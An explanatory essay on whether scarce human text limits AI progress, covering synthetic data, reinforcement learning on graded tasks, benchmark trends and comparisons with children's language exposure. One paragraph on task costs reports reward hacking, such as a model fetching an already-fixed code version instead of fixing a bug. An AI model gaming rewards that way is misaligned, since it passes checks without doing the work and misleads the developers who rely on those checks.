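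The inequality is correct, but it limits what an ideal reader could learn, one with unlimited computing power who draws every possible conclusion from a text. Real models fall far short of this. The rules of arithmetic already determine the product of any two large numbers, so by this measure a page of worked multiplications contains no new information. A student still learns from the page, and so does a model, because someone has already worked out the answers from the rules. Synthetic text can store the results of computation, including proofs and working programs, in a form that a model can learn from.

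Rearranging known facts helps for a similar reason. Yang and colleagues note that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails to infer that B is A. An ideal reader would gain nothing from seeing the sentence reversed, but the model needs text that states it. They attribute the success of their method to the same weakness, and say a better architecture might pick up the relations between documents unaided. If that's right, rearranged text is useful partly because current models learn inefficiently from text, and it should become less useful as they improve.

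Neither of these gains protects a model from its own mistakes. If it works out a consequence wrongly, training on the result makes the mistake more likely next time. An outside check can prevent this. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to a programming problem, three of them work, and a test identifies the three. A new model trained only on those three will be better than the first at such problems, even though the first model wrote them all. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites work in which synthetic data recovered the normal gains from scale once a verification signal was available. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies the same principle during training.

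Only some checks add new facts about the world. A proof checker applies the rules of logic, so an ideal reader could have worked out its results without it. A laboratory test of a proposed drug, or a customer's report that some advice failed, does add new facts. The inequality then no longer applies, because the synthetic text depends on more than the old text. People also check AI-written pages when they choose which ones to publish and correct them first, though no one has measured how much this improves the web as training data.

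Synthetic text is therefore most promising in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and follow from information the model already has. It is least useful for events that nobody has yet described and for facts that appear in only a few documents, since paraphrasing can preserve those facts but can't add new ones.

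## Has progress slowed as new text has become scarcer?

In late 2024, well before the median forecast date for running out of human text, several prominent people in AI said the supply of data had already peaked. Two years of results are now available to test their claim.

### "Peak data"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had been one of the most influential advocates of scaling, so his change of view drew a lot of attention. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off, as *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* recounts. A month later, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, he compared data to a fossil fuel and predicted that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, he reasoned that compute keeps growing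 but data does not, because there is only one internet.

Low (2024) reports that Sutskever thought existing data could still take AI further, and that he expected developers to turn to synthetic data and to agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The comparison of data with oil is loose, since training on a page doesn't use it up. The Decoder suggests that Sutskever probably meant the knowledge a model can extract from text, which copying the text does not increase.

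In January 2025, xAI founder Elon Musk made the stronger claim that AI training had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in the previous year, according to TRT World. He thought developers could now add only synthetic data, with models writing essays and grading their own work, and he worried about how to tell an invented answer from a real one. Taken literally, his claim doesn't fit estimates of how much text exists. The largest disclosed datasets of 2024 held around 15 trillion tokens, while the indexed web holds perhaps 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text. The claim is more plausible if he meant only the best sources, such as books and scientific papers.

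### The disappointment over GPT-4.5

The release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm the pessimists' view. OpenAI had used about ten times as much compute to pretrain it as for GPT-4, but many people found it underwhelming. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI itself considered the model worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI also charged $75 per million input tokens, 15 times the price of GPT-4o, according to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*.

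Some of the disappointment came from expectations. Each new whole number in the GPT series had meant roughly 100 times the compute of the last, so a tenfold increase was only half a generation. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow estimated how much such an increase should have improved test scores, using the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months. These models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and were trained with similar methods, so their scores show roughly how performance rises with pretraining compute. tmychow extrapolated from GPT-4 at that rate and found that GPT-4.5 was on the trend or above it.

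That makes a sudden collapse in returns unlikely, but the test is lenient. OpenAI built GPT-4.5 with two more years of improvements in methods and data filtering than it had for GPT-4, so the model should have beaten a trend based on compute alone.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gives a broader comparison by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, meaning one that learns to work through a problem in writing before answering. It scores 137.6, about two points above the trend for comparable models and higher than any earlier one. But two reasoning models released shortly before it score higher still. OpenAI's o1, released two months earlier, scores 142.7, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days earlier, scores 141.8.

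### Compute moved to later stages of training

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives an explanation for the pause in pretraining that doesn't involve a shortage of text. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. For example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match the earlier results of $200 million and $2 million.

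Such a saving in compute also reduces the demand for text. Under the square-root rule, a model trained with a tenth of the pretraining compute needs about a third of the tokens, which offsets 1.3 years of dataset growth.

DeepSeek's models provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained network as DeepSeek-V3 and released it less than four weeks after V3. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. The extra training used very little new human text, yet it produced a gain that had been taking non-reasoning models about a year.

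OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because post-training a large one takes more time and experiments, and because it needed a competitive product quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scores 12 points higher.

Hardware was a limit too. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size GPT-5 would have needed to continue the old pattern, would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, according to You's estimate for *Transformer*. Amin Tootoonchian, GPT-4.5's chief system architect, explained in an interview quoted by Lockwood that even that model had needed more compute than any one of OpenAI's clusters could supply.

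Epoch AI expected this low-compute source of progress to run out. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. After that, developers could not keep multiplying post-training compute without also multiplying total training compute, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It acknowledged that a shortage of good text or of practice tasks might prevent this.

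Larger pretraining runs seem to have returned, though the evidence is indirect. Some outside observers suspect that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both released in November 2025, were the first leading models since GPT-4 to get much of their improvement from a bigger run. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports a sign that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is larger than any earlier public model from Anthropic. It did unusually well on a test of factual knowledge, and accuracy on that test closely tracks size among open-weight models. Its price was also double that of Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning for the model the company released in September 2026. Latent Space calls that model the first from Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres.

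None of these companies has published how much compute or text it used. A larger model doesn't prove that its developer found more text, because a developer with a fixed supply of text would also use extra compute to train a model with more parameters. A larger training run didn't guarantee a lead either. Grok 4 had the largest known training run when xAI released it in July 2025, but it scores 146.9, about two points below the trend for that month.

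### Practice problems as a source of data

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the main method behind reasoning models, replaces human-written examples with the model's own attempts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI in January 2026, describe a task as an instruction plus a grader, which is usually a program. They describe an environment as whatever the model can act on while it works, such as a folder of code or a copy of a website.

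For example, a model might be given a software project with a known bug. It reads and edits the files and runs the code, and then the grader runs tests that the bug had caused to fail. The model attempts the same task many times. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the choices made in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Developers can also use the successful attempts as ordinary training text for the same model or another one.

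This only works if the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose a successful attempt scores 1, a failed attempt scores 0, and a share p of the attempts succeed. In the simplest version of the method, each attempt counts according to how far its score is from the average:

success: 1 − p  failure: −p

If every attempt fails, p is 0 and each failure counts for −0, so nothing changes. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. The chance of getting at least one success in k attempts is

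1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task 2% of the time has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If it solves the task only once in 10,000 attempts, that chance is below 1%, and nearly all the compute is wasted. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks with a minimum pass rate of 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

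Practice therefore depends on pretraining for its first successes. A network with random parameters would choose tokens at random. If only one ten-token program solves a problem, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the network's chance of producing that program is about 1 in 10⁴⁷ on each attempt. The model learns roughly what a solution looks like from human text, and practice can then improve the model further than the text does.

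Models also acquire information slowly through practice. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, even if the attempt is thousands of tokens long, whereas in pretraining the model learns from every token. The grade makes up for this by giving the model information about its own mistakes, which no existing text describes.

Mathematics and programming came first because their results are easy to check. A mathematics problem with a known answer needs no environment, and software projects often come with their own tests. Both fields also had plenty of text to start from. lvwerra's *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* reports that there are 28 million public code repositories with over a billion recorded changes, and that the developers of one mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math, gathered up to 1 trillion tokens of mathematical text, some of it synthetic.

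From this, lvwerra argues that models become good wherever data is plentiful and stay weak elsewhere. The main example of a weak area is experimental science, where published papers leave out most of the failed experiments and discussions behind their results, and checking a new claim often takes a laboratory. The argument is convincing about where progress came first, but less so in its claim that models show no notable generalisation beyond their training tasks. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* mentions that in 2026 an OpenAI model solved a longstanding problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. No training text could have contained the solution.

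### What the tasks cost

Most of Barber and Denain's sources put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with rare software tasks reaching $20,000. Environments cost more, but each can serve hundreds of tasks. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack can cost about $300,000. Buyers who want exclusive use pay four to five times as much.

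Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. If spent entirely on individual tasks, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them, at $200 to $2,000 each. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend even more on compute, about $2,400 for each task they train on, so buying a cheap but faulty task wastes more money than it saves.

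Faults are common because models find ways to earn the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the code in which someone has already fixed it. Several interviewees named reward hacking as their chief concern. They could find experts to write tasks, but had more trouble managing them and checking their work as their numbers grew. Even a sound test may not measure what matters, because only some of the programs that pass it are well designed.

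Spending more money will not be enough to turn every skill into such a task. In early 2026, demand was growing fastest for tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports and building spreadsheets, where a program can compare the result with a correct one. Mathematics tasks were becoming less popular, partly because the skills a model learns from them transfer less well to other work.

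### The case for learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond what people know. They said that in mathematics, programming and science, developers had used, or would soon use, most of the data good enough to improve a strong model. They proposed agents that keep learning over long periods from the effects of their own actions. The agents' rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam results, instead of a person's opinion of an answer.

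One example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. This increased its data about a thousandfold, and a shortage of human text does not limit data produced this way.

The example is easier than the cases Silver and Sutton hoped to reach. A computer can check a formal proof with certainty and little computation, while a course of treatment may take months to produce a single result that is hard to interpret. Current models also seem to learn poorly in the continuous way that Silver and Sutton describe. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems can learn from experience, and the first results suggested that they struggle to. So far, experience has helped mostly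 when developers turn it into tasks and train models on it in bulk.

### Better data or better models?

More text does not reliably make a better model. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion tokens, and it scores 130.5 on the capabilities index. DeepSeek-V3 used slightly less compute and 14.8 trillion tokens, and it scores 133.1. The margins of error overlap, but Scout shows no clear advantage from training on nearly three times as much text.

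In a September 2026 article for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han tried to measure how much developers had gained from better text and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published model recipe (the network design and training settings) and one public text dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was UltraFineWeb, a large web collection filtered by a program that learned to predict which pages improve a model.

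They then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Since loss on different texts isn't comparable, they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They compared two bodies of text by measuring how much less compute a model needed to reach the same score with the newer one. If the old text takes 10¹⁹ FLOP and the new text takes 8.3 × 10¹⁷, the gain is twelvefold.

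At the largest budget, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the six years, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

| Improvement, 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 1.51 times | 12.0 times |
| Model recipe alone | 1.24 times | 3.7 times |
| Both together | 1.57 times | about 15 times |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the two gains being independent. If they were, using both should give 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44 times. Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But their measured annual rate for the two together compounds to only about 15 times, and even the top of its error range gives about 20. Either the gains overlap a good deal, or the method of converting scores into compute is unreliable.

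The experiment's small scale is another reason for caution. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a model that follows the Chinchilla ratio has about 290 million parameters and trains on 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText is larger than that, so the experiment measured the benefit of choosing better text when there was more than enough. A frontier developer whose training run needs 40 trillion tokens can't keep only the best few pages in every hundred. Patel and Han expect careful selection to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well.

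They also think the comparison understates the value of work on models. Much of that work made large-scale training possible by preventing runs from failing or running out of memory, and a small experiment doesn't measure this benefit. The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a mixed collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and code, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests consist mainly of questions in ordinary English.

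Other estimates disagree on both the total and the share due to data. Ho and colleagues estimate that pretraining efficiency improves about threefold a year overall, which compounds to more than 700 times over six years, although their range is very wide. They had estimated a total gain of about 22,000 times for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain that total through specific changes to models and training methods, and could account for a gain of 6,930 times. This leaves a factor of about three for everything else, including better data. However, both studies measured how well models predict text, and better data may improve test scores more than it improves prediction.

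No one yet knows what share of past progress came from data. But if Patel and Han's results hold even roughly for larger models, part of that progress came from a source that developers cannot rely on indefinitely. Most of the collections they tested are selections from the same Common Crawl archive, and choosing more carefully from it can only bring limited gains. Their experiment did not cover synthetic text or expert-written data, which could become new sources of progress.

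### Capabilities since 2024

Progress shows no overall slowdown. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, whereas the best non-reasoning models had improved by about 6 points a year. The table compares some record-setting reasoning models with the 14-point trend.

| Model | Released | Score | Trend at that date |
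|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168.0 |

Globaia, which tracks Epoch AI's data, gives Fable 5.2 a score of 174. That is six points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it, and at the top of the 90% range from Epoch AI's fit for that date (164.5 to 174.05). The exact lead is uncertain because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the data used to fit the trend, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave its score as 162 two weeks later. A correction of a point or two would still leave Fable 5.2 well above the trend.

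The date of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, found that the rate of progress nearly doubled, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, but dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Reasoning models may therefore not fully explain the acceleration.

Progress has been fastest where answers are easy to check. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 88% that June, and GPT-6 Astra reached 98% in September. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four broader measures: the capabilities index, a combined mathematics score, and the length of software tasks that models can complete half the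 time. All three lean towards mathematics and programming.

The fourth, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed steady improvement with no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. But it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would be hard to detect. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that lead the index. Both results suggest that the index overstates how evenly models have improved, although neither shows that progress has slowed.

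The strongest of the three "data wall" claims is that a shortage of new text stops progress. This record refutes that claim for the period up to late 2026. Sutskever correctly predicted that developers would change how they train models, but larger pretraining runs appear to have returned within about a year of his talk.

It is not publicly known whether any company has used all the available text, because the leading developers don't disclose their datasets. A company could have done so already and kept improving its models through practice and larger networks.

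It also does not refute the claim that scarcity lowers the return on compute. The index scores finished models, so gains from reinforcement learning could easily hide a fall in the return from pretraining. If the best models had stayed on the non-reasoning trend, they would have scored about 146 in November 2026, 28 points below Fable 5.2. That gap roughly indicates how much developers gained from everything that changed after 2024. No developer has published a frontier-scale comparison that isolates the effect of text.

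## How much data does a person learn from?

Children learn to talk and reason from far fewer words than language models are trained on. By about age 12, a child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words, while developers train leading models on tens of trillions of tokens. Some researchers object that this comparison leaves out nearly everything a child sees, hears and touches. No company has published a test of how well a frontier model would do with far less text.

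### Counting the words

Researchers have directly measured how much speech young children hear. Between 2006 and 2009, researchers in Colorado had 329 families put a small recorder in the clothes of a child aged 2 to 48 months. Software then estimated how many adult words were audible near the child in a 12-hour day. The average was about 12,700 words a day, or about 4.6 million a year. This count includes conversations between adults but not television or the speech of other children. The most and least talkative 2% of families differed by about 20,000 words a day.

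The daily amount hardly changed with age after the first few months. If it stayed the same, a child would hear about 56 million words by age 12. The usual figure of 100 million comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. According to *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023), the challenge's organisers assumed that children meet 2 million to 7 million words a year. Even at the highest rate, 100 million words would take 14 years, so the figure is generous for speech alone, though it leaves room for books and television.

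Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour from birth to adulthood. With 16 waking hours a day, that gives:

2,000 words × 16 hours × 365 days × 18 years ≈ 210 million words

Patel rounds this to 200 million tokens. At 0.8 words per token it would be about 260 million, but the difference is too small to matter here. The hourly rate is about double what the recorders picked up around small children, which seems reasonable for someone who also reads.

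The psychologist Michael Frank (2023) gives a wider range. A literate 20-year-old may have encountered 400 million words or more, while someone who does not read and grew up with little language around them may have encountered only 30 million. The table compares these estimates with the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train the larger version of DeepSeek-V4.

| Person | Words | Tokens | DeepSeek-V4's tokens, relative to the person's |
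|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20, little language and no reading | 30 million | 38 million | 880,000 times |
| Age 12, at the recorded rate | 56 million | 70 million | 470,000 times |
| Age 12, BabyLM's round figure | 100 million | 125 million | 260,000 times |
| Age 18, at Patel's rate | 210 million | 260 million | 130,000 times |
| Age 20, keen reader | 400 million | 500 million | 66,000 times |

The largest disclosed datasets contain roughly a few hundred thousand times as much language as most people encounter. Patel's figure of close to a million is right for people who encounter very little language, or for a model trained on hundreds of trillions of tokens. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* calculates that a child would have to hear 200 million words a day until age 13 to match a training set of about a trillion words. To match DeepSeek-V4's training set, the child would have to hear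 more than 5 billion words a day.

### Counting what the eyes take in

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, argued in 2024 that a small child has in fact taken in far more data than any language model. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out the calculation. It starts from the optic nerves, the bundles of fibres that carry signals from the eyes to the brain, and assumes that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours:

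2 million fibres × 10 bytes a second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The largest text datasets of the time held about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at 2 bytes per token, so the child has taken in more than 50 times as much data. LeCun concluded that text is too scarce, and carries too little information per second, to teach a system how the world works.

In the LessWrong post *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), Samuel Knoche checked LeCun's inputs. His biggest correction was to lower the rate per fibre from 10 bytes (80 bits) a second to 10 bits. The lower figure comes from a 2006 study by Koch and colleagues, who measured how much information the output cells of guinea-pig retinas transmit in response to natural-looking scenes. They estimated that the roughly one million output cells in a human retina send about 10 million bits a second in total,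 or 10 bits per fibre. This estimate extrapolates from another species and assumes that the fibres carry roughly independent signals. If neighbouring fibres often carry the same information, the true total is lower.

Knoche also counts the second eye as adding only 20% more information, because both eyes see nearly the same scene. By the age of 12, a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds:

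1 million fibres × 10 bits a second × 1.2 × 200 million seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

For the text, Knoche uses 40 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 4 Scout's training set. One of two reasonable ways to convert these to bits is to count the storage they need. A computer needs 16 bits to store a token from a vocabulary of about 65,000, because 16 binary digits can distinguish 65,536 possibilities. The stored text then comes to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ bits, and the child has taken in about 4 times as much.

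But stored text takes up more bits than its information requires. After "once upon a", the next word is almost certainly "time", so reading it tells you very little. Knoche assumes that a token carries about 4 bits of information on average, given the text before it. At that rate, the text contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, and the child's total is 15 times as large.

The ratio of 15 is the more consistent of the two because it measures text by its information, as the retinal figure does, instead of by storage space. It could be somewhat low, since Chinchilla's loss of about 1.94 works out at 2.8 bits per token, which would raise the ratio to about 21. But as Knoche acknowledges, the retinal figure doesn't allow for repetition over longer periods. A child who looks at the same bedroom wall every morning for years learns almost nothing new from it, yet the optic nerve keeps sending signals.

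LeCun's more recent version of the argument no longer has the fiftyfold advantage of the 2024 version, and it is close to Knoche's numbers. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he says that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes and that a four-year-old has taken in roughly the same amount through vision. Knoche's rates give 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes for a child of that age.

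### Why bits and tokens give opposite answers

Patel also counts sensory input, but estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. That is hundreds of times less than a large text dataset, whereas Knoche's estimate is several times more than one. They disagree mainly because they use different units.

A model that handles images usually compresses each picture into a limited number of tokens rather than treating every bit as a separate piece of data. Villalobos and colleagues assumed about 30 tokens for each second of video. At that rate, 12 years of waking life comes to only 6 billion tokens, each representing about 400,000 bits from the optic nerves. Knoche suggests that a child's sensory experience would match or exceed a frontier training set even when counted in a multimodal model's tokens. But the supporting calculation is in bits, and at 30 tokens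 a second the claim is wrong by a factor of several thousand.

The answer also depends on where one measures the data. A commenter on Knoche's post cites an estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits a second, about 80 times Knoche's figure for the optic nerves. But a participant in the forum discussion *Data and tokens a 30 year old human trains on* points out that most visual data never gets from the retina to the optic nerve. The table shows how much the choice of measure changes the comparison between a 12-year-old and 40 trillion tokens of text.

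| What is counted | Child by age 12 | Text | Child relative to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals at the sense organs, against information in text | 2 × 10¹⁷ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | 1,250 times as much |
| Signals in the optic nerves, against information in text | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | 15 times as much |
| Signals in the optic nerves, against stored text | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ bits | 4 times as much |
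| Video tokens, at 30 a second | 6 billion tokens | 40 trillion tokens | 1/6,700 |
| Words only | 125 million tokens | 40 trillion tokens | 1/320,000 |

None of these figures measures how much a learner can use. A short warning about a hot stove contains few bits, but it may be far more useful to a child than the steady flow of bits from leaves moving in the wind. LeCun's own research reflects this, since it aims to build systems that predict an abstract description of what happens next in a video and ignore the details that nobody could predict. LeCun also argues that the redundancy of video is useful, because a system can learn by predicting one part of a scene from another. That may be true, but redundancy also makes the number of bits a poor guide to how much there is to learn.

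### Evidence from blindness and deafness

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, objected in a comment on Knoche's post that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are basically as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. If people learned quickly because they take in so much visual data, those born blind should be at a great disadvantage.

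Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision supplies more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain, and that vision and hearing together supply more than 99.5%. If those shares and Knoche's estimate for vision are right, a blind 12-year-old would have received at most about a seventh as much information as the text dataset contains, compared with 15 times as much for a sighted child. A deafblind child would have received less than a tenth as much as the dataset contains. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading develop full general intelligence from far fewer than 200 million tokens of language.

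One could reply that the other senses supply more data than Byrnes thinks. Knoche guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of limb position might together double the total. If so, a blind child would still take in about 15 times as much information as the text contains. Neither Byrnes's figure nor Knoche's is a measurement, and they differ by a factor of about a hundred.

A better reply is that a modest amount of direct experience may be enough. Knoche argues that children learn most of what a word means without language and then attach the word to it. A blind child can learn what a cup is by picking it up, drinking from it and dropping it. On this view, contact with the world matters much more than the number of bits, because a child can learn through one sense much of what they would have learned through another. The child may also inherit some useful structure, which a text model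 lacks.

Losing a sense may still impair language ability. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, says that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks, although their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, often remains normal. Part of any such difference in deaf people could come from having had too little language they could follow when they were young. The essay takes normal fluid intelligence as evidence that sensory bandwidth cannot be critical, and that seems right. Blindness is good evidence that the volume of visual data does not explain human learning, but it doesn't show how well anyone would learn from text alone, because no person has ever done so.

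Byrnes also points out that a fair comparison would count the images in a model's training data. Many recent models, such as Kimi K2.5, were trained on plenty of images.

### Models trained on a child's share of text

The BabyLM Challenge tests what a language model can learn from as many words as a child encounters. Since 2023 it has had one track for models trained on up to 10 million words and another for up to 100 million. The standard 100-million-word collection for 2025 contained 29 million words from recorded conversations with children, 26 million from children's books and 20 million from film subtitles. Most of the rest came from an encyclopedia in simple English and from everyday conversations.

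Models learn a surprising amount of grammar from this. The main test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best entry it reviewed scored 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which had trained on trillions of tokens.

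The models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear but still master. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who moved the first one would say "is the dog that barking is hungry?" Bazin and colleagues report that the models they reviewed scored barely above chance on forming questions, and that training on 50 million words instead of 10 million did not help. Children handle grammar much as adults do by the age of five, when Bazin and colleagues estimate they have heard about 50 million words. The Colorado recordings imply roughly half that number.

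The contest also gives models an advantage over children by letting them train on the same text repeatedly. The first two editions set no limit on this repetition. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the current limits as 100 million words of total exposure in the smaller track and 1 billion in the larger, or ten passes over a full-sized dataset. Bazin and colleagues object that a child hears each sentence only once. The organisers defended the earlier rules by arguing that people can return to what they remember. It is unknown how much of a child's learning comes from doing so, which means "100 million words" is not quite the same thing for a child and a model.

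Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the 2026 edition added a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese. In early May, the best scores on each language's version of BLiMP were 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). Those were early entries, but the English score was below the 86% that an entry had reached two years before.

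Language models trained on 100 million words or fewer do much worse on tests of world knowledge than on tests of grammar. On EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge on which guessing again scores 50%, the best model in the 100-million-word track had scored 59.5% when *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared. One model in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), trained on 10 million words, scored 69.6% on the grammar test BLiMP but only 50.4% on EWoK. One would expect this gap in a model that learns only from text, because every sentence gives some evidence about grammar, but a particular fact may come up once or not at all, and people seldom write down what every child can see.

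The models also can't pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, a skill that makes larger models so useful. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing for this skill and concluded that it does not develop reliably with so little data. They cite earlier research in which the mechanism behind it appeared only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens, at least 20 times the number in 100 million words. Frank contrasts this with children who have heard very little language and can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. He wrote in 2023 that models trained on human-like amounts of text produced incoherent autocomplete at best.

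Adding pictures has not closed the gap so far. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in the track for text and images beat the organisers' baseline models. The track's only entry in 2025 scored 49.0 on the language tests, compared with 54.7 and 55.8 for the baselines. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the rules were partly to blame, because entrants had to use image data that another model had already processed. Captioned photographs also reproduce little of a child's experience of moving around and handling things.

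An experiment with a real child's recordings was more encouraging. A boy named Sam wore a head-mounted camera for a total of 61 hours between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of his waking time. Wai Keen Vong of New York University and colleagues trained a model on still frames from the video and transcripts of what people were saying at the time, and published the results in *Science* in 2024. The recordings contained only about 250,000 words, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*, yet the model learned to connect words with the things they refer to.

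This suggests that some word learning needs little data when words and sights occur together. One outside researcher told Science News, in *How do babies learn words?*, that infants may not need many specialised built-in mechanisms to begin learning words. That claim covers only the start of word learning. Most two-year-olds understand about 300 words, according to Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, and they go on to form sentences and hold conversations, which takes more than matching words to pictures.

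## Is evolution the human counterpart of pretraining?

A common reply to the figures on childhood is that they count only one life. On this view, evolution has already trained a newborn's brain and childhood only finishes the training, so a model's trillions of tokens should be compared with the whole history of the child's ancestors. A model starts from random parameters, so its training has to make up for all of that history.

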